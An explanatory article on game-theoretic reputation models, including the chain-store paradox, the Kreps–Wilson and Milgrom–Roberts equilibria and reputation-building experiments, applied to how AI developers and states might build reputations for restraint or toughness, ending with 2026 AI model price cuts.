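# Reputation models of restraint and toughness among AI developers and states

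## What is a reputation in game theory, and who watches AI developers and states?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In game theory, a player's reputation is the probability, as other players estimate it from what the player does, that it is the kind that always behaves in a certain way. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, a set of MIT lectures (Wolitzky, 2024), defines a player's reputation as its opponents' belief about its type.

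Economists built the first reputation models in 1982, partly to explain why an established chain store might fight new competitors at a loss. The same reasoning applies to companies that build the most advanced AI systems, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and to governments that compete over those systems. A company that holds back a risky model today may want a reputation for restraint, so that others expect it to hold back the next one too. Restraint here means giving up speed, sales or power to lower risk or reassure others. A government that answers every provocation, though doing so hurts it, may want a reputation for toughness, which means accepting a loss now to punish, outrun or deter a rival.

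### Games, payoffs and rounds

A game has players, actions open to each player, and payoffs, which are numbers measuring how much each player values each outcome. In *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) use a small example in which a firm chooses high or low effort, and a customer, who cannot see the effort before buying, chooses a customised or standard product. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell.

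| | Customer buys customised | Customer buys standard |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes high effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm makes low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mailath and Samuelson were not writing about AI, but their example can illustrate it. High effort would be thorough safety testing before a release. A business would make the customised purchase by rebuilding its operations around one lab's model, and the standard purchase by staying free to switch to another lab's the next month.

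Low effort earns the firm 3 instead of 2 if the customer buys the customised product, and 1 instead of 0 if the customer buys the standard one. The customer can work this out and buys the standard product, so each side gets 1, although high effort and a customised product would have given the firm 2 and the customer 3. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

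The firm's situation changes when it plays repeatedly. A round is one occasion on which a player acts and others observe and then respond. The firm is a long-run player because it cares about many future rounds, while each customer is a short-run player who cares only about the present purchase. The firm's discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight it puts on the next round relative to this one. A payoff of 1 in every round forever is worth 10 today if d is 0.9, but only 2 if d is 0.5. A chance that the race ends also lowers d. A lab that would otherwise weight next year at 0.95, but sees a one-in-five chance that the race will be over by then, should act as if d were 0.76.

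### Types, priors and equilibrium

A reputation model drops the assumption, made so far, that everyone knows what the firm wants. A player's type is its private characteristics, such as what it values, which others can only estimate. A committed type always acts the same way, whatever the immediate gain. For example, it might always fight a rival or never release an unsafe model. An opportunistic type weighs gains and losses, and imitates a committed type only while doing so benefits it.

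Economists often call the opportunist the "rational" type, but the committed player can be rational too. Mailath and Samuelson point out that one can describe a committed type as an ordinary player who gets a payoff of 1 from its favoured action and 0 from anything else. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, prove more generally that any game with committed types and a fixed number of rounds is strategically equivalent to one in which the players' only uncertainty is about each other's payoffs. A lab committed to safety, for example, could be one whose leaders fear a disaster more than they want market share.

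Before the first round, observers assign a prior probability, p0, to a player being a committed type. This probability can be tiny but must be above zero, because observers who are certain that no lab would ever hold back on principle will read every delay as opportunism.

These games are usually solved using perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which includes players' beliefs as well as their strategies. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists its requirements for a simple case with one sender and one receiver. After any action by the sender, the receiver must hold a belief about the sender's type and respond in the best way given that belief. The sender's behaviour must be the best one given the receiver's response. Beliefs must follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, wherever it applies.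 The rule does not apply after an action that has zero probability in the equilibrium, because the formula would divide by zero. The modeller has to choose beliefs for those cases, and the choice can affect the result.

### What one delay teaches

In an invented example, observers give a lab a 10% chance of being committed to safety. A committed lab always delays a risky release, and an opportunistic lab delays one time in three. The lab has a risky model ready and delays its release.

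There is a 10% chance that the lab is committed and certain to delay, and a 90% chance that it is opportunistic and delays one time in three. The total chance of a delay was therefore 10% plus 30%, or 40%. The chance that a lab that delayed is committed is 10 divided by 40, so the lab's new reputation is 25%. In Wolitzky's general formula, when a player takes the action that the committed type always takes, its new reputation equals its old one divided by the probability that observers had put on that action.

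If the opportunist's habits stay the same, a second delay raises the reputation to 50%, a third to 75% and a fourth to 90%. A single risky release at any point drops it to zero, because a committed lab never makes one. In this model, later good conduct cannot restore it.

How much observers learn from a delay depends on how likely an opportunist was to delay too. If opportunists had delayed nine times in ten, the first delay would have raised observers' estimate that the lab was not an opportunist from 10% to only about 11%. If opportunists had never delayed, the first delay would have proved that the lab was not one. A costly signal is an action that is informative because an opportunist would lose too much by copying it.

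Customers care about the lab's type only because it helps them predict what the lab will do next. They expected careful conduct with probability 40% before the first delay, 50% after one delay and 67% after two. In Mailath and Samuelson's table, the customised product is the better buy once the chance of high effort exceeds one half. So after two delays the customer commits to the lab, while still thinking there is an even chance that it is an opportunist. Wolitzky notes more generally that a long record of one action may never convince observers that the player is committed, but it convinces them that the action will continue, which is enough to change how they respond.

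The one-in-three figure is an assumption. In an equilibrium, the fraction must follow from the opportunist's own incentives, since a lab will delay on some occasions and release on others only if both are worth the same to it, including their effects on future rounds. A larger prize for releasing therefore changes the fraction, and with it what observers can infer from a delay.

### Esteem, promises and punishment

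In game theory, a reputation is always for some particular conduct, whereas in everyday speech it means general public esteem. People may admire a lab for its chatbot without expecting it ever to hold back a release. Some formal work on AI keeps closer to the everyday sense. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells its AI model to competing firms, such as travel agencies running customer chatbots. An accident brings those firms reputational losses or regulatory penalties, which the paper treats as a cost. No one in the paper's model revises a belief about what kind of company the provider is.

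A published promise is also different from a committed type. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly, and calls it credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. A committed type may not have bound itself to anything, and holds back simply because that is how it behaves. If committed and opportunistic labs would all publish the same safety policy, publishing it leaves the 10% probability unchanged. The policy may still matter later, because it gives observers a standard for recognising a breach.

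Reputation is most easily confused with cooperation that rests on threats. Even if the customers in the earlier example know exactly what the firm wants, they can expect high effort, provided that one lapse would make them buy the standard product forever after. High effort earns the firm 2 in every round, while a lapse earns 3 once and 1 in every later round. The firm therefore keeps up high effort whenever d is at least one half.

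Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, argues that the common description of such a firm as keeping up its reputation adds nothing to the analysis, because customers learn nothing about the firm from its conduct. The arrangement is also fragile in theory, because the same game has another equilibrium in which effort is low forever, and the firm's past conduct doesn't rule it out. If there is a small chance that the firm is a type that always makes high effort, its record matters because customers are unsure which type it is, and Mailath shows that a sufficiently patient firm then earns close to 2 in every equilibrium.

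*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that know each other's payoffs and choose how fast to develop. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes more likely as the leader's capability runs ahead of safety research. The firms can pace themselves because each sees that a sprint would set off a race, but at intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Firms that rely on threats in this way can agree to start again after a breach. In a reputation model, starting again is harder if the breach has shown that a firm is an opportunist, because the other firm still knows this.

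### The audiences

Six audiences have reason to form beliefs about a lab or a state, and they act differently on the same belief. The entries below are inferences from each audience's interests, not findings.

| Audience | If it believes the player is restrained | If it believes the player is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Build lasting operations on the lab's models; pay extra for reliability | Buy for performance and keep a second supplier ready |
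| Recruits | Join for the safety work, or avoid a lab that may fall behind | Join to work at the frontier, or leave over the risks |
| Investors | Expect slower sales and fewer disasters | Expect a larger market share and a greater chance of a ruinous failure |
| Rival labs | Slow down too, or seize the chance to overtake | Leave a contested market, or race because waiting gains nothing |
| Regulators | Rely more on the lab's own reports | Demand outside tests and hold up releases |
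| Foreign governments | Negotiate, and put off sabotage or attack | Avoid provoking the state, or strike before it pulls ahead |

Rival labs are the audience whose reaction to a reputation for restraint is hardest to predict. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. A rival's reputation for restraint is a reason to slow down for leaders who would pause if others did, but a lab that wants only to win can use it to get ahead.

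In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. The signatures don't show whether employees' views on pace decide where they work.

Foreign governments have the most drastic options, including preventive war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In one version of the model, an adversary refrains from preventive war only while the chance of later being dominated is below its loss from the war divided by its loss from domination. If domination would be ten times as bad as the war, the adversary attacks once it puts that chance at just over 10%. The customer in Mailath and Samuelson's table, by contrast, needs only to think good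 conduct more likely than not. A reputation that satisfies a lab's customers may therefore do very little to reassure a foreign government.

Audiences also do not separate labs from states. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's champion Go program, which found that Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A lab's conduct can therefore affect a government's reputation even if the government has done nothing.

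A player may also want to look restrained to some observers and tough to others. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a model of people who delegate decisions to AI, cites work by the economists Heski Bar-Isaac and Joyee Deb on reputations that are good with one audience and bad with another. Even a single audience may need to see both qualities. Patell and Guest, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, note that deterrence requires a believable threat to act if the adversary misbehaves and a believable assurance of restraint if it does not.

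Audiences also differ in how far ahead they look. Wolitzky contrasts a worker who proves herself to a market, which pays her each period what it thinks she is worth, with one who must convince a boss. The boss is a long-run player and can wonder whether her good work will stop once she is promoted. One-time customers resemble the market, while regulators, rival labs and foreign governments are more like the boss, so a good record is less likely to convince them.

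### How little work puts committed types into AI races

Very few formal models of AI competition contain a committed type. The early repeated model in *To regulate or not* (2019) has teams that always, never or conditionally comply with safety precautions, and teams caught cutting corners may lose their users, but no team holds beliefs about another's type. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model states with hidden capabilities, but each state chooses a level of safety only once. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a single-move contest between two countries and leaves repeated play and differing beliefs to later work. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) lists reputational concerns among the features of real races that its short, stylised race leaves out.

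Two works come closer. Patell and Guest give a state a private type, restrained or aggressive, and a common prior, which is the right starting point. But the state sends only one signal, so it cannot build a reputation over repeated rounds. The closest match is *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm may face a "crazy type" that never stops developing, an idea that Fudenberg and Koh take from the 1982 chain-store models. When firms have too little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium has them racing until disaster strikes. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria. The only committed type is the one that never stops, and stopping is irreversible, so a firm cannot earn a reputation for restraint by holding back one release after another. The theory for that case, which matters most to a lab hoping to be known for safety, has to come from economic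 models of firms and customers and from international relations.

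## How can a small doubt about a player's type make toughness pay?

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store that meets a new competitor in one town after another, and he proved that it should never fight any of them. He still thought a sensible chain would fight the early ones. The 1982 models from which *Racing to Ruin* borrows its "crazy type" show that the chain would fight early competitors if they had a slight doubt about its type.

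### Selten's chain store

Suppose the chain has shops in twenty towns, each with one possible challenger. The challengers decide in turn whether to enter the market, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. When a challenger enters, the chain, as the incumbent, either fights, for example with a price war that hurts both sides, or concedes and shares the market. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives the payoffs below. The last column is for a committed fighter, which Selten's version does not include.

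| | Challenger | Opportunistic incumbent | Committed fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger stays out | 0 | a | a |
| Challenger enters, incumbent concedes | b | 0 | −1 |
| Challenger enters, incumbent fights | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

The deterrence value, a, is greater than 1 here, so the incumbent gains more from keeping one challenger out than it loses in a fight. The temptation to enter, b, lies between 0 and 1. The challenger's average payoff from entering is b minus the probability of a fight, so it enters whenever it thinks that probability is below b.

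If there were only one town, an opportunist would concede, because 0 is better than −1, so the challenger would enter. In a second Nash equilibrium, the challenger stays out for fear of a fight. The incumbent loses nothing by threatening to fight as long as nobody enters. But the challenger has no reason to believe the threat, since an opportunist facing a new shop would do better to concede.

Selten's result, known as the chain-store paradox, is that an opportunist incumbent concedes in all twenty towns and earns nothing, even though fighting early looks profitable. If a is 2, an incumbent that fought in the first three towns and frightened off the other seventeen challengers would earn 34 minus 3, or 31. But in the last town no later challenger remains to frighten, so an opportunist concedes there whatever has happened before, and the last challenger, who can work this out, enters. In the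 nineteenth town, fighting would reduce the opportunist's payoff by 1 and could not change what happens in the twentieth, so it concedes there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier town back to the first.

Wolitzky explains why the backward induction result seems paradoxical. If an incumbent facing a thousand challengers has fought the first hundred, backward induction still implies that challenger 101 should enter and expect a concession, although that prediction has failed a hundred times. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, trace the problem to common knowledge. Everyone knows that conceding is better for the incumbent, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Challengers who have no doubt about the incumbent can learn nothing from its actions.

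### Adding a committed fighter

In Kreps and Wilson's model, the challengers initially assign a small probability, p0, to the incumbent being a committed fighter with the payoffs in the last column. Such an incumbent might have unusually low costs or an owner who enjoys being tough. Here n is the number of rounds left, including the current one, and p is the probability the challengers currently assign to the incumbent being committed. The equilibrium is as follows.

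- The committed fighter always fights.
- The challenger stays out if p is greater than b^n and enters if p is smaller. If they are equal, it stays out with probability 1/a.
- The opportunist concedes in the last round. Before that, it fights for certain if p is at least b^(n−1). If p is smaller, it fights with probability (1 − b^(n−1))p / ((1 − p)b^(n−1)).

The powers of b come from working backwards. In the last round only a committed incumbent fights, so the chance of a fight is p, and the challenger stays out if p is above b. With two rounds left, an opportunist gains from fighting only if the last challenger might then stay out, which requires the belief that the incumbent is committed to reach b after the fight. That belief is p divided by the probability observers had given to a fight, so it rises to exactly b when that probability was p/b. The current challenger therefore stays out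 if p/b is above b, which means p is above b². Each further round multiplies the threshold by b again.

The opportunist's formula follows from the same division. With n rounds left, the total chance of a fight must be p/b^(n−1). Committed incumbents account for p of this, and opportunists, who are 1 − p of all incumbents, must account for the rest.

When p is below b^(n−1), the opportunist must randomize between fighting and not fighting. If challengers expected an opportunist never to fight, a single fight would convince them that the incumbent was committed. All later challengers would stay out, so an opportunist would want to fight. If they expected an opportunist always to fight, they would learn nothing from a fight. The next challenger would enter anyway, and the opportunist would have lost 1 for no benefit. In equilibrium, a fight is just informative enough to make the next challenger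 indifferent between entering and staying out. That challenger stays out with probability 1/a, and the incumbent gains a when it does, so the average gain from a fight is 1, which equals the loss from fighting.

### Ten per cent doubt, followed to the end

In Kreps and Wilson's example, p0 is 1/10 and b is 1/2, so a challenger enters if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 1/2. The table shows how the game is played as long as the incumbent has never conceded.

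| Rounds left | Belief above which the challenger stays out | Current belief | Challenger | Opportunist's chance of fighting an entrant | Belief after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1/32 or less | 1/10 | Stays out | Certain | 1/10 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/10 | Stays out | 7/9 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/10 | Enters | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4, after one fight | Indifferent | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2, after two fights | Indifferent | Zero | 1 |

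With four rounds left, an opportunist might already concede, but the total chance of a fight is still 80%, so the challenger stays out. Because nobody has tested the incumbent, the belief that it is tough is still 1/10.

With three rounds left, the challenger enters because the total chance of a fight is 40% and it accepts anything below 50%. These numbers match those of the invented lab in the previous section. There, the one-in-three chance that an opportunist fights was an assumption, but here it is the only probability at which the opportunist is willing to randomise.

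The opportunist concedes with probability 2/3, and the two remaining challengers then enter and meet no resistance. With probability 1/3 it fights and loses 1, and its reputation rises to 1/4. The next challenger then expects a fight with probability 1/2 and, if a is 2, stays out half the time.

If that challenger stays out, the incumbent earns 2 and the belief stays at 1/4. This is too low to deter the final challenger, who enters, and the opportunist concedes. If the next challenger enters instead, the opportunist again fights one time in three. A second fight raises the belief to 1/2, and the final challenger stays out half the time. If it enters, the opportunist concedes because there are no more challengers to deter.

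The opportunist earns zero on average over these last three rounds, so all of its gain comes earlier. With twenty towns and a equal to 2, the first seventeen challengers stay out without any price war, and the incumbent earns 34, compared with zero in Selten's game. The challengers stay out because they can work out that either type of incumbent would certainly fight an early entrant.

The doubt can be much smaller than 10%. Kreps and Wilson note that a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough if more than ten rounds remain. In a long series of rounds, any chance above zero raises the opportunist's average earnings per round from 0 to nearly *a*.

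Earlier economists had asked what an incumbent could do in advance, such as building spare factory capacity, to make fighting its best response when a rival arrived. Kreps and Wilson conclude that in a repeated game the incumbent needs only to make fighting possible and perhaps to raise the probability that challengers assign to its being willing to fight. But if a challenger also has a reputation to protect, both sides may fight, each waiting for the other to give in.

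### Why one concession ends the reputation

A committed fighter never concedes, so one concession drops the incumbent's reputation to zero, as one risky release did for the invented lab. Every later challenger knows it faces an opportunist, and Selten's backward induction applies from then on.

Bayes' rule doesn't determine challengers' beliefs in two cases, so Kreps and Wilson had to choose those beliefs. If an incumbent that has already conceded fights a later entrant, they assume that challengers ignore the fight. In the early rounds, when both types would fight, a concession has zero probability, and they assume that challengers would take it as proof of opportunism. The second assumption is stronger than necessary, because in the example any probability of toughness below 1/16 after an early concession would lead to the same play.

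The result can fail if challengers draw an odd conclusion from a fight. Suppose there are two rounds, b is 1/2, and challengers start out two-thirds sure that the incumbent is committed. In one equilibrium, both types concede in the first round because the second challenger would take a fight as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson rule out this equilibrium by requiring that a fight never make challengers less confident that the incumbent is committed. The path of play is then unique unless p0 equals a power of b.

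These models make reputation powerful by making it easy to destroy. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, examines a series of loans in which players think that moves sometimes go wrong, as when a cheque is lost in the post. Suppose lenders are 90% sure that a borrower is honest. They also believe that one honest repayment in twenty fails to arrive, and that one intended default in twenty becomes a payment by mistake. If an opportunist would try to default on this loan, a missed payment lowers the lenders' confidence from 90% to about 32%. If an opportunist would also try to default on the next loan, a repayment then brings it back to 90%. A reputation of this sort can survive a lapse, but Schmidt also calculates that if accidents are too common, an opportunist has no reason to imitate an honest borrower.

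### What Milgrom and Roberts add

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts reached the same idea independently and published it in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*. Their model shows how predatory pricing can be rational, contrary to a common view among economists that John McGee had set out most fully. On that view, a price war loses money, the rival knows that it is temporary, and new rivals appear once prices go back up. Milgrom and Roberts accept that fighting always earns less than sharing in any single market, but in their model an incumbent fights because later challengers are watching. It does not need to drive out the present rival, only to make entry less attractive than challengers' other uses for their money.

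Their challengers instead allow a small chance that the incumbent follows a fixed rule, either always fighting or always sharing. Otherwise the incumbent weighs costs and benefits, and only it knows its cost of fighting, which can take any value in a range. Challengers also differ in how good their alternatives are.

No one has to randomise in this version. In each round, incumbents fight if fighting costs them less than a cut-off, and concede otherwise. The cut-off is higher when more markets are still open to entry, because a reputation is worth more when the incumbent can use it more often. An incumbent that would fight to protect five markets would therefore also fight to protect ten, and a fight near the end is stronger evidence of low costs than a fight at the start. Milgrom and Roberts prove that this is the only equilibrium, without needing Kreps and Wilson's extra condition on beliefs.

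This model also produces actual fights. Some challengers have such poor alternatives that they enter even when a price war is certain. Early challengers have a further reason to try, because until someone enters they cannot rule out that the incumbent always shares. In Kreps and Wilson's example, by contrast, nobody enters until three rounds from the end. Milgrom and Roberts mention early twentieth-century government studies that found shipping lines using "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, and the price wars Procter & Gamble faced when it brought Folger's coffee to the eastern United States to compete with Maxwell House. They concede that it is hard to establish whether the shipping lines cut prices to deter later entrants.

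Toughness can pay even when no challenger doubts the incumbent's type. Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that similar equilibria exist when every challenger knows that the incumbent is an opportunist but is not certain that the other challengers know. Each then expects the incumbent to fight to impress the others, and so stays out. Selten's result is fragile because it depends on common knowledge, which is a very strong assumption about any real group of competitors.

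### How far the answer depends on the assumed type

The weak point of these models is that their results depend on which committed type the modeller chooses. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a modeller who picked the small uncertainty cleverly could get any result, and wrote that nothing in game theory helps with the choice. In the simplest case, given by Wolitzky, there is a small chance that the incumbent is committed to conceding, and challengers still enter in every round.

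In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a general theorem about small doubts over players' types. It covers repeated games in which all the players are long-run players and move at the same time. The theorem starts with a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game and any achievable outcome that gives every player more. Each player has a small chance of being committed to playing its part in the better outcome until someone deviates, and the one-round equilibrium after that. If the game has enough rounds, there is an equilibrium in which average payoffs are close to those of the better outcome. Uncommitted players act as if they were committed until near the end, because deviating would lose them the gains still to come.

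For example, if there is a small chance that each AI lab is the type that holds back as long as its rivals do, the labs could sustain almost any level of mutual restraint that they all prefer to a race. This result would depend on the modeller's choice of type. A different type could support a different outcome, and the theorem does not specify which types real labs suspect each other of being.

Wolitzky replies that such sets of types are themselves special, since each contains one type built to produce the desired result. In 1989, Fudenberg and David Levine looked for a minimum payoff that the long-run player must earn in every equilibrium, rather than working out the exact equilibrium. Observers may consider many committed types possible, as long as they give some probability to the one that the player would most like them to believe in. For the chain store, that type is the committed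 fighter. A patient enough incumbent facing short-run challengers then earns nearly a per round, whatever other types observers consider possible.

This answers much of the objection for the chain store, because a modeller no longer has to know everything that challengers might suspect. It does not answer the objection when all the players look far ahead, as two rival labs or two governments usually do.

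### Lending experiments

In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) tested the theory with a lending game instead of a price war. One borrower met eight lenders in turn, and each lender saw the borrower's record. Repaying a loan takes the place of fighting an entrant, because it costs an opportunist something now but keeps later lenders willing to lend. Schmidt gives the payoffs, in experimental francs, for the sessions in which one borrower in three was honest.

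| | Lender | Opportunistic borrower |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan, repaid | 40 | 60 |
| Loan, default | −100 | 150 |

The experimenters gave the honest borrowers payoffs that made repaying the best choice. Lending is worthwhile only if the chance of repayment is at least 11/14, or about 79%. With 11/14 in place of b in the Kreps–Wilson rules, an opportunist should always repay in the first three rounds and start defaulting some of the time in the fourth.

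After many repetitions, the participants came fairly close to the equilibrium. Opportunists defaulted more often as the end approached, as the theory predicts, but they repaid later into the game and more often than they would in equilibrium. Some lenders lent to borrowers who had already defaulted, which should never happen in theory.

Camerer and Weigelt explained the extra repayment by a "homemade" prior, a belief that people bring to the laboratory. Behaviour fitted the theory if lenders thought that 17% of the borrowers with opportunistic payoffs would act honestly anyway. On the payoffs above, that belief moves the first defaults from the fourth round to the fifth. The estimate was about the same in sessions where one borrower in ten was honest and in sessions where the experimenters created no honest borrowers. In the second kind of session, the theory predicts no lending without a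 homemade prior.

This gives some support to the idea that a doubt is always present, whether or not the modeller puts it there. But Schmidt notes that the 17% rests on data from a single round, the first in which many borrowers defaulted. He fitted several models to all the rounds, allowing for a share of choices made at random. In the sessions without honest borrowers, the standard equilibrium fitted best when every choice was random, so it explained nothing. Adding a homemade prior cut the random share to 48% in the first third of the sessions and 19% in the last third. However, Schmidt found that the size of the adjustments needed was not consistent across the different designs.

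Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, roughly repeated one of Camerer and Weigelt's designs, with six rounds and the same lender throughout, and then lowered what an opportunist earned by defaulting. In equilibrium, borrowers default at a rate that keeps the lender indifferent between lending and not lending. That rate depends on the lender's payoffs, so it should not have changed. Lenders should have lent less often, because a borrower with less to gain from defaulting needs a smaller reward for repaying. Participants responded in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction, and a homemade prior could not explain it. People seem to have understood that a reputation was worth having, but not to have balanced each other's incentives as the equilibrium requires.

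### Chain-store experiments and a sugar monopoly

In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) ran the chain-store game itself, with one incumbent facing eight challengers in turn. Opportunistic incumbents often fought all the early entrants, whether or not the experimenters had created any committed fighters. Selten's backward induction therefore failed even in the sessions that came closest to meeting its assumptions. But Jung and colleagues also rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's more exact predictions, and Schmidt notes that homemade priors would not explain the differences.

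Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, used the same payoffs with students at Princeton and made one incumbent in three a committed fighter. An opportunist earned 300 points if the challenger stayed out, 160 if it conceded and 70 if it fought. Compared with conceding, it lost 90 points by fighting and gained 140 by deterring a challenger, so a is 140/90, or about 1.56. In theory, the first three challengers in the eight-round game should all have stayed out. After that, about 36% (1 − 1/a) should have entered against an incumbent that had never conceded.

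More than 80% of the first challengers in a four-round version entered, as did a similar share in the eight-round game. Most opportunists conceded to them. In the following rounds, opportunists who had never conceded fought more often, and from the third round challengers tended to avoid them. Many opportunists kept fighting until the second-to-last round, longer than the theory recommends. Tingley and Walter report the same tendency in the earlier experiment by Jung and colleagues, where half of the inexperienced opportunists who had never conceded still fought in the second-to-last round.

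A taste for fighting does not explain this, because opportunists in a one-round version chose to fight only 8% of the time. Repetition mattered, although playing eight rounds instead of four had much less effect than the theory implies. Tingley and Walter found that much of the early conceding came from participants who conceded in almost every round, some of whom wrote afterwards that conceding always earned the most points. Other participants fought nearly every time. This population is closer to Milgrom and Roberts's model, in which some incumbents always share, than to Kreps and Wilson's, and it gives early challengers a good reason to enter.

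The experiments are good evidence that people build reputations for toughness and that others respond to them, but weaker evidence about real companies. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) argue that the experiment by Jung and colleagues can show little about behaviour outside the laboratory because the choices in it were extremely simple.

Genesove and Mullin (2015), in *Predation and its rate of return*, give evidence from a real monopoly, the American Sugar Refining Company between 1887 and 1914. By comparing prices with production costs, they show that the price wars after two major entries were predatory, and they conclude that these worked by strengthening the company's reputation as a willing predator. The company fought only when doing so cost it relatively little. The clearest benefit was that it could buy up entrants and small rivals more cheaply, which the chain-store models leave out.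 The price wars may also have kept later competitors from adding capacity, but Genesove and Mullin are less sure of this.

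## When does an AI developer gain from a name for relentless competition?

In an AI version of the chain-store game, an established lab such as OpenAI or Google is the incumbent. The challengers are start-ups, rival labs and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each challenger must decide whether to pay for its next training run. The incumbent fights by accepting a loss to make that run unprofitable. It might cut prices, hire away the challenger's researchers, rush out a competing model or contract for far more computing power than its sales justify.

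In a hypothetical example, a training run costs a challenger $2 billion and brings in $3 billion if the incumbent leaves its prices alone, or $1 billion if the incumbent cuts them. The challenger gains or loses $1 billion, so it enters if it thinks a price cut is less than 50% likely. This corresponds to b = 1/2 in Kreps and Wilson's game. A price cut costs the incumbent $2 billion, and keeping one challenger out earns it $4 billion, so a is 2.

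The analogy is weaker for price wars. A chain store can cut prices in one town and keep them up in the other nineteen, whereas a lab's published price applies to every customer. A lab can limit its losses by cutting the price of only the model that competes most directly with the challenger's.

### When a fight pays

Fighting a challenger benefits a firm only if other potential challengers are watching and might otherwise enter. Milgrom and Roberts mention IBM, whose pricing against makers of equipment that plugged into its computers suggested it feared that a mild response would invite more of them. For an AI lab, the important watchers may be investors deciding whether to back the next start-up.

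Keeping challengers out must also be worth more to an incumbent than a fight costs. This condition is harder to meet when several incumbents share the benefit. If three leading labs shared the $4 billion equally, a lab that spent $2 billion on a price cut would gain only about $1.3 billion. No lab would cut prices just to deter challengers, though each would want another to do so. This problem does not arise in the chain-store models, which have only one incumbent.

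Finally, challengers must find the committed type believable. In AI this could be a leader who would rather lose money than come second. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a greater risk in moving too slowly. An opportunist could say the same, but Zuckerberg is more credible because he controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so other investors cannot overrule him. OpenAI and Anthropic have less freedom to lose money because both must show Wall Street a sustainable business before they go public, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026). A challenger could reasonably expect them to end a price war sooner than Meta would.

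### Belief and built capacity

A statement of resolve affects a challenger only if the challenger believes it, but a finished data centre lets its owner serve more customers, which hurts even a challenger that thinks the owner is timid.

*Reputation, Disclosure, and the Scope of Entry* (2025) models this kind of advantage. An incumbent invests an amount x, and then it and an entrant each choose how much to sell in a market of size A. The incumbent sells (A + 2x)/3 and the entrant (A − x)/3, and each firm's operating profit is the square of its sales. If A is 3 and the incumbent invests nothing, both firms earn 1. If x is 1.5, the incumbent earns 4, before the cost of the investment, and the entrant earns 0.25. An entrant that must spend 0.5 to launch would then stay out, whatever it believes about the incumbent's type.

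In this model the incumbent invests even in the final period, because some investment is profitable in itself, whereas an opportunistic chain store never fights in the last town. This suggests asking of real cases whether the company would have made the same move if no later rival had been watching.

A contract for future capacity commits a company more than an announcement does, but less than a finished building does. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) describes a purchase commitment as a signed promise to pay for servers, power or buildings that the supplier has not yet delivered. A company that owes the money anyway has more reason to cut prices to fill the capacity, so the contract changes its incentives before construction ends. However, capacity does not always hurt rivals. Google, for example, rents its own AI chips to Anthropic, a competitor.

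The table separates these effects. Its entries are inferences from the models.

| Incumbent's move | Effect on a challenger whose beliefs do not change |
|---|---|
| Statement of resolve | None |
| Price cut | Loses sales while the cut lasts |
| Hiring raid | Loses researchers and pays more to keep the others |
| Rushed counter-release | Loses sales if the new model is good |
| Signed contract for computing power | Faces an incumbent with more reason to fill its capacity |
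| Finished data centre | Faces a larger competitor for as long as the centre runs |

### Price cuts in 2026

The price cut most like a fight in a single town came on 30 July 2026, when OpenAI cut the prices of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. Luna had launched in June at $1 per million input tokens, the fragments of text by which labs charge, and $6 per million output tokens. The cut brought those prices down to $0.20 and $1.20. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, had released a small model in April at $0.14 and $0.28. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, notes that without the cut Luna would have lost to another DeepSeek model in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost per task. OpenAI kept the price of its larger model, Sol, unchanged for three more weeks, then cut it by about 20% for three months.

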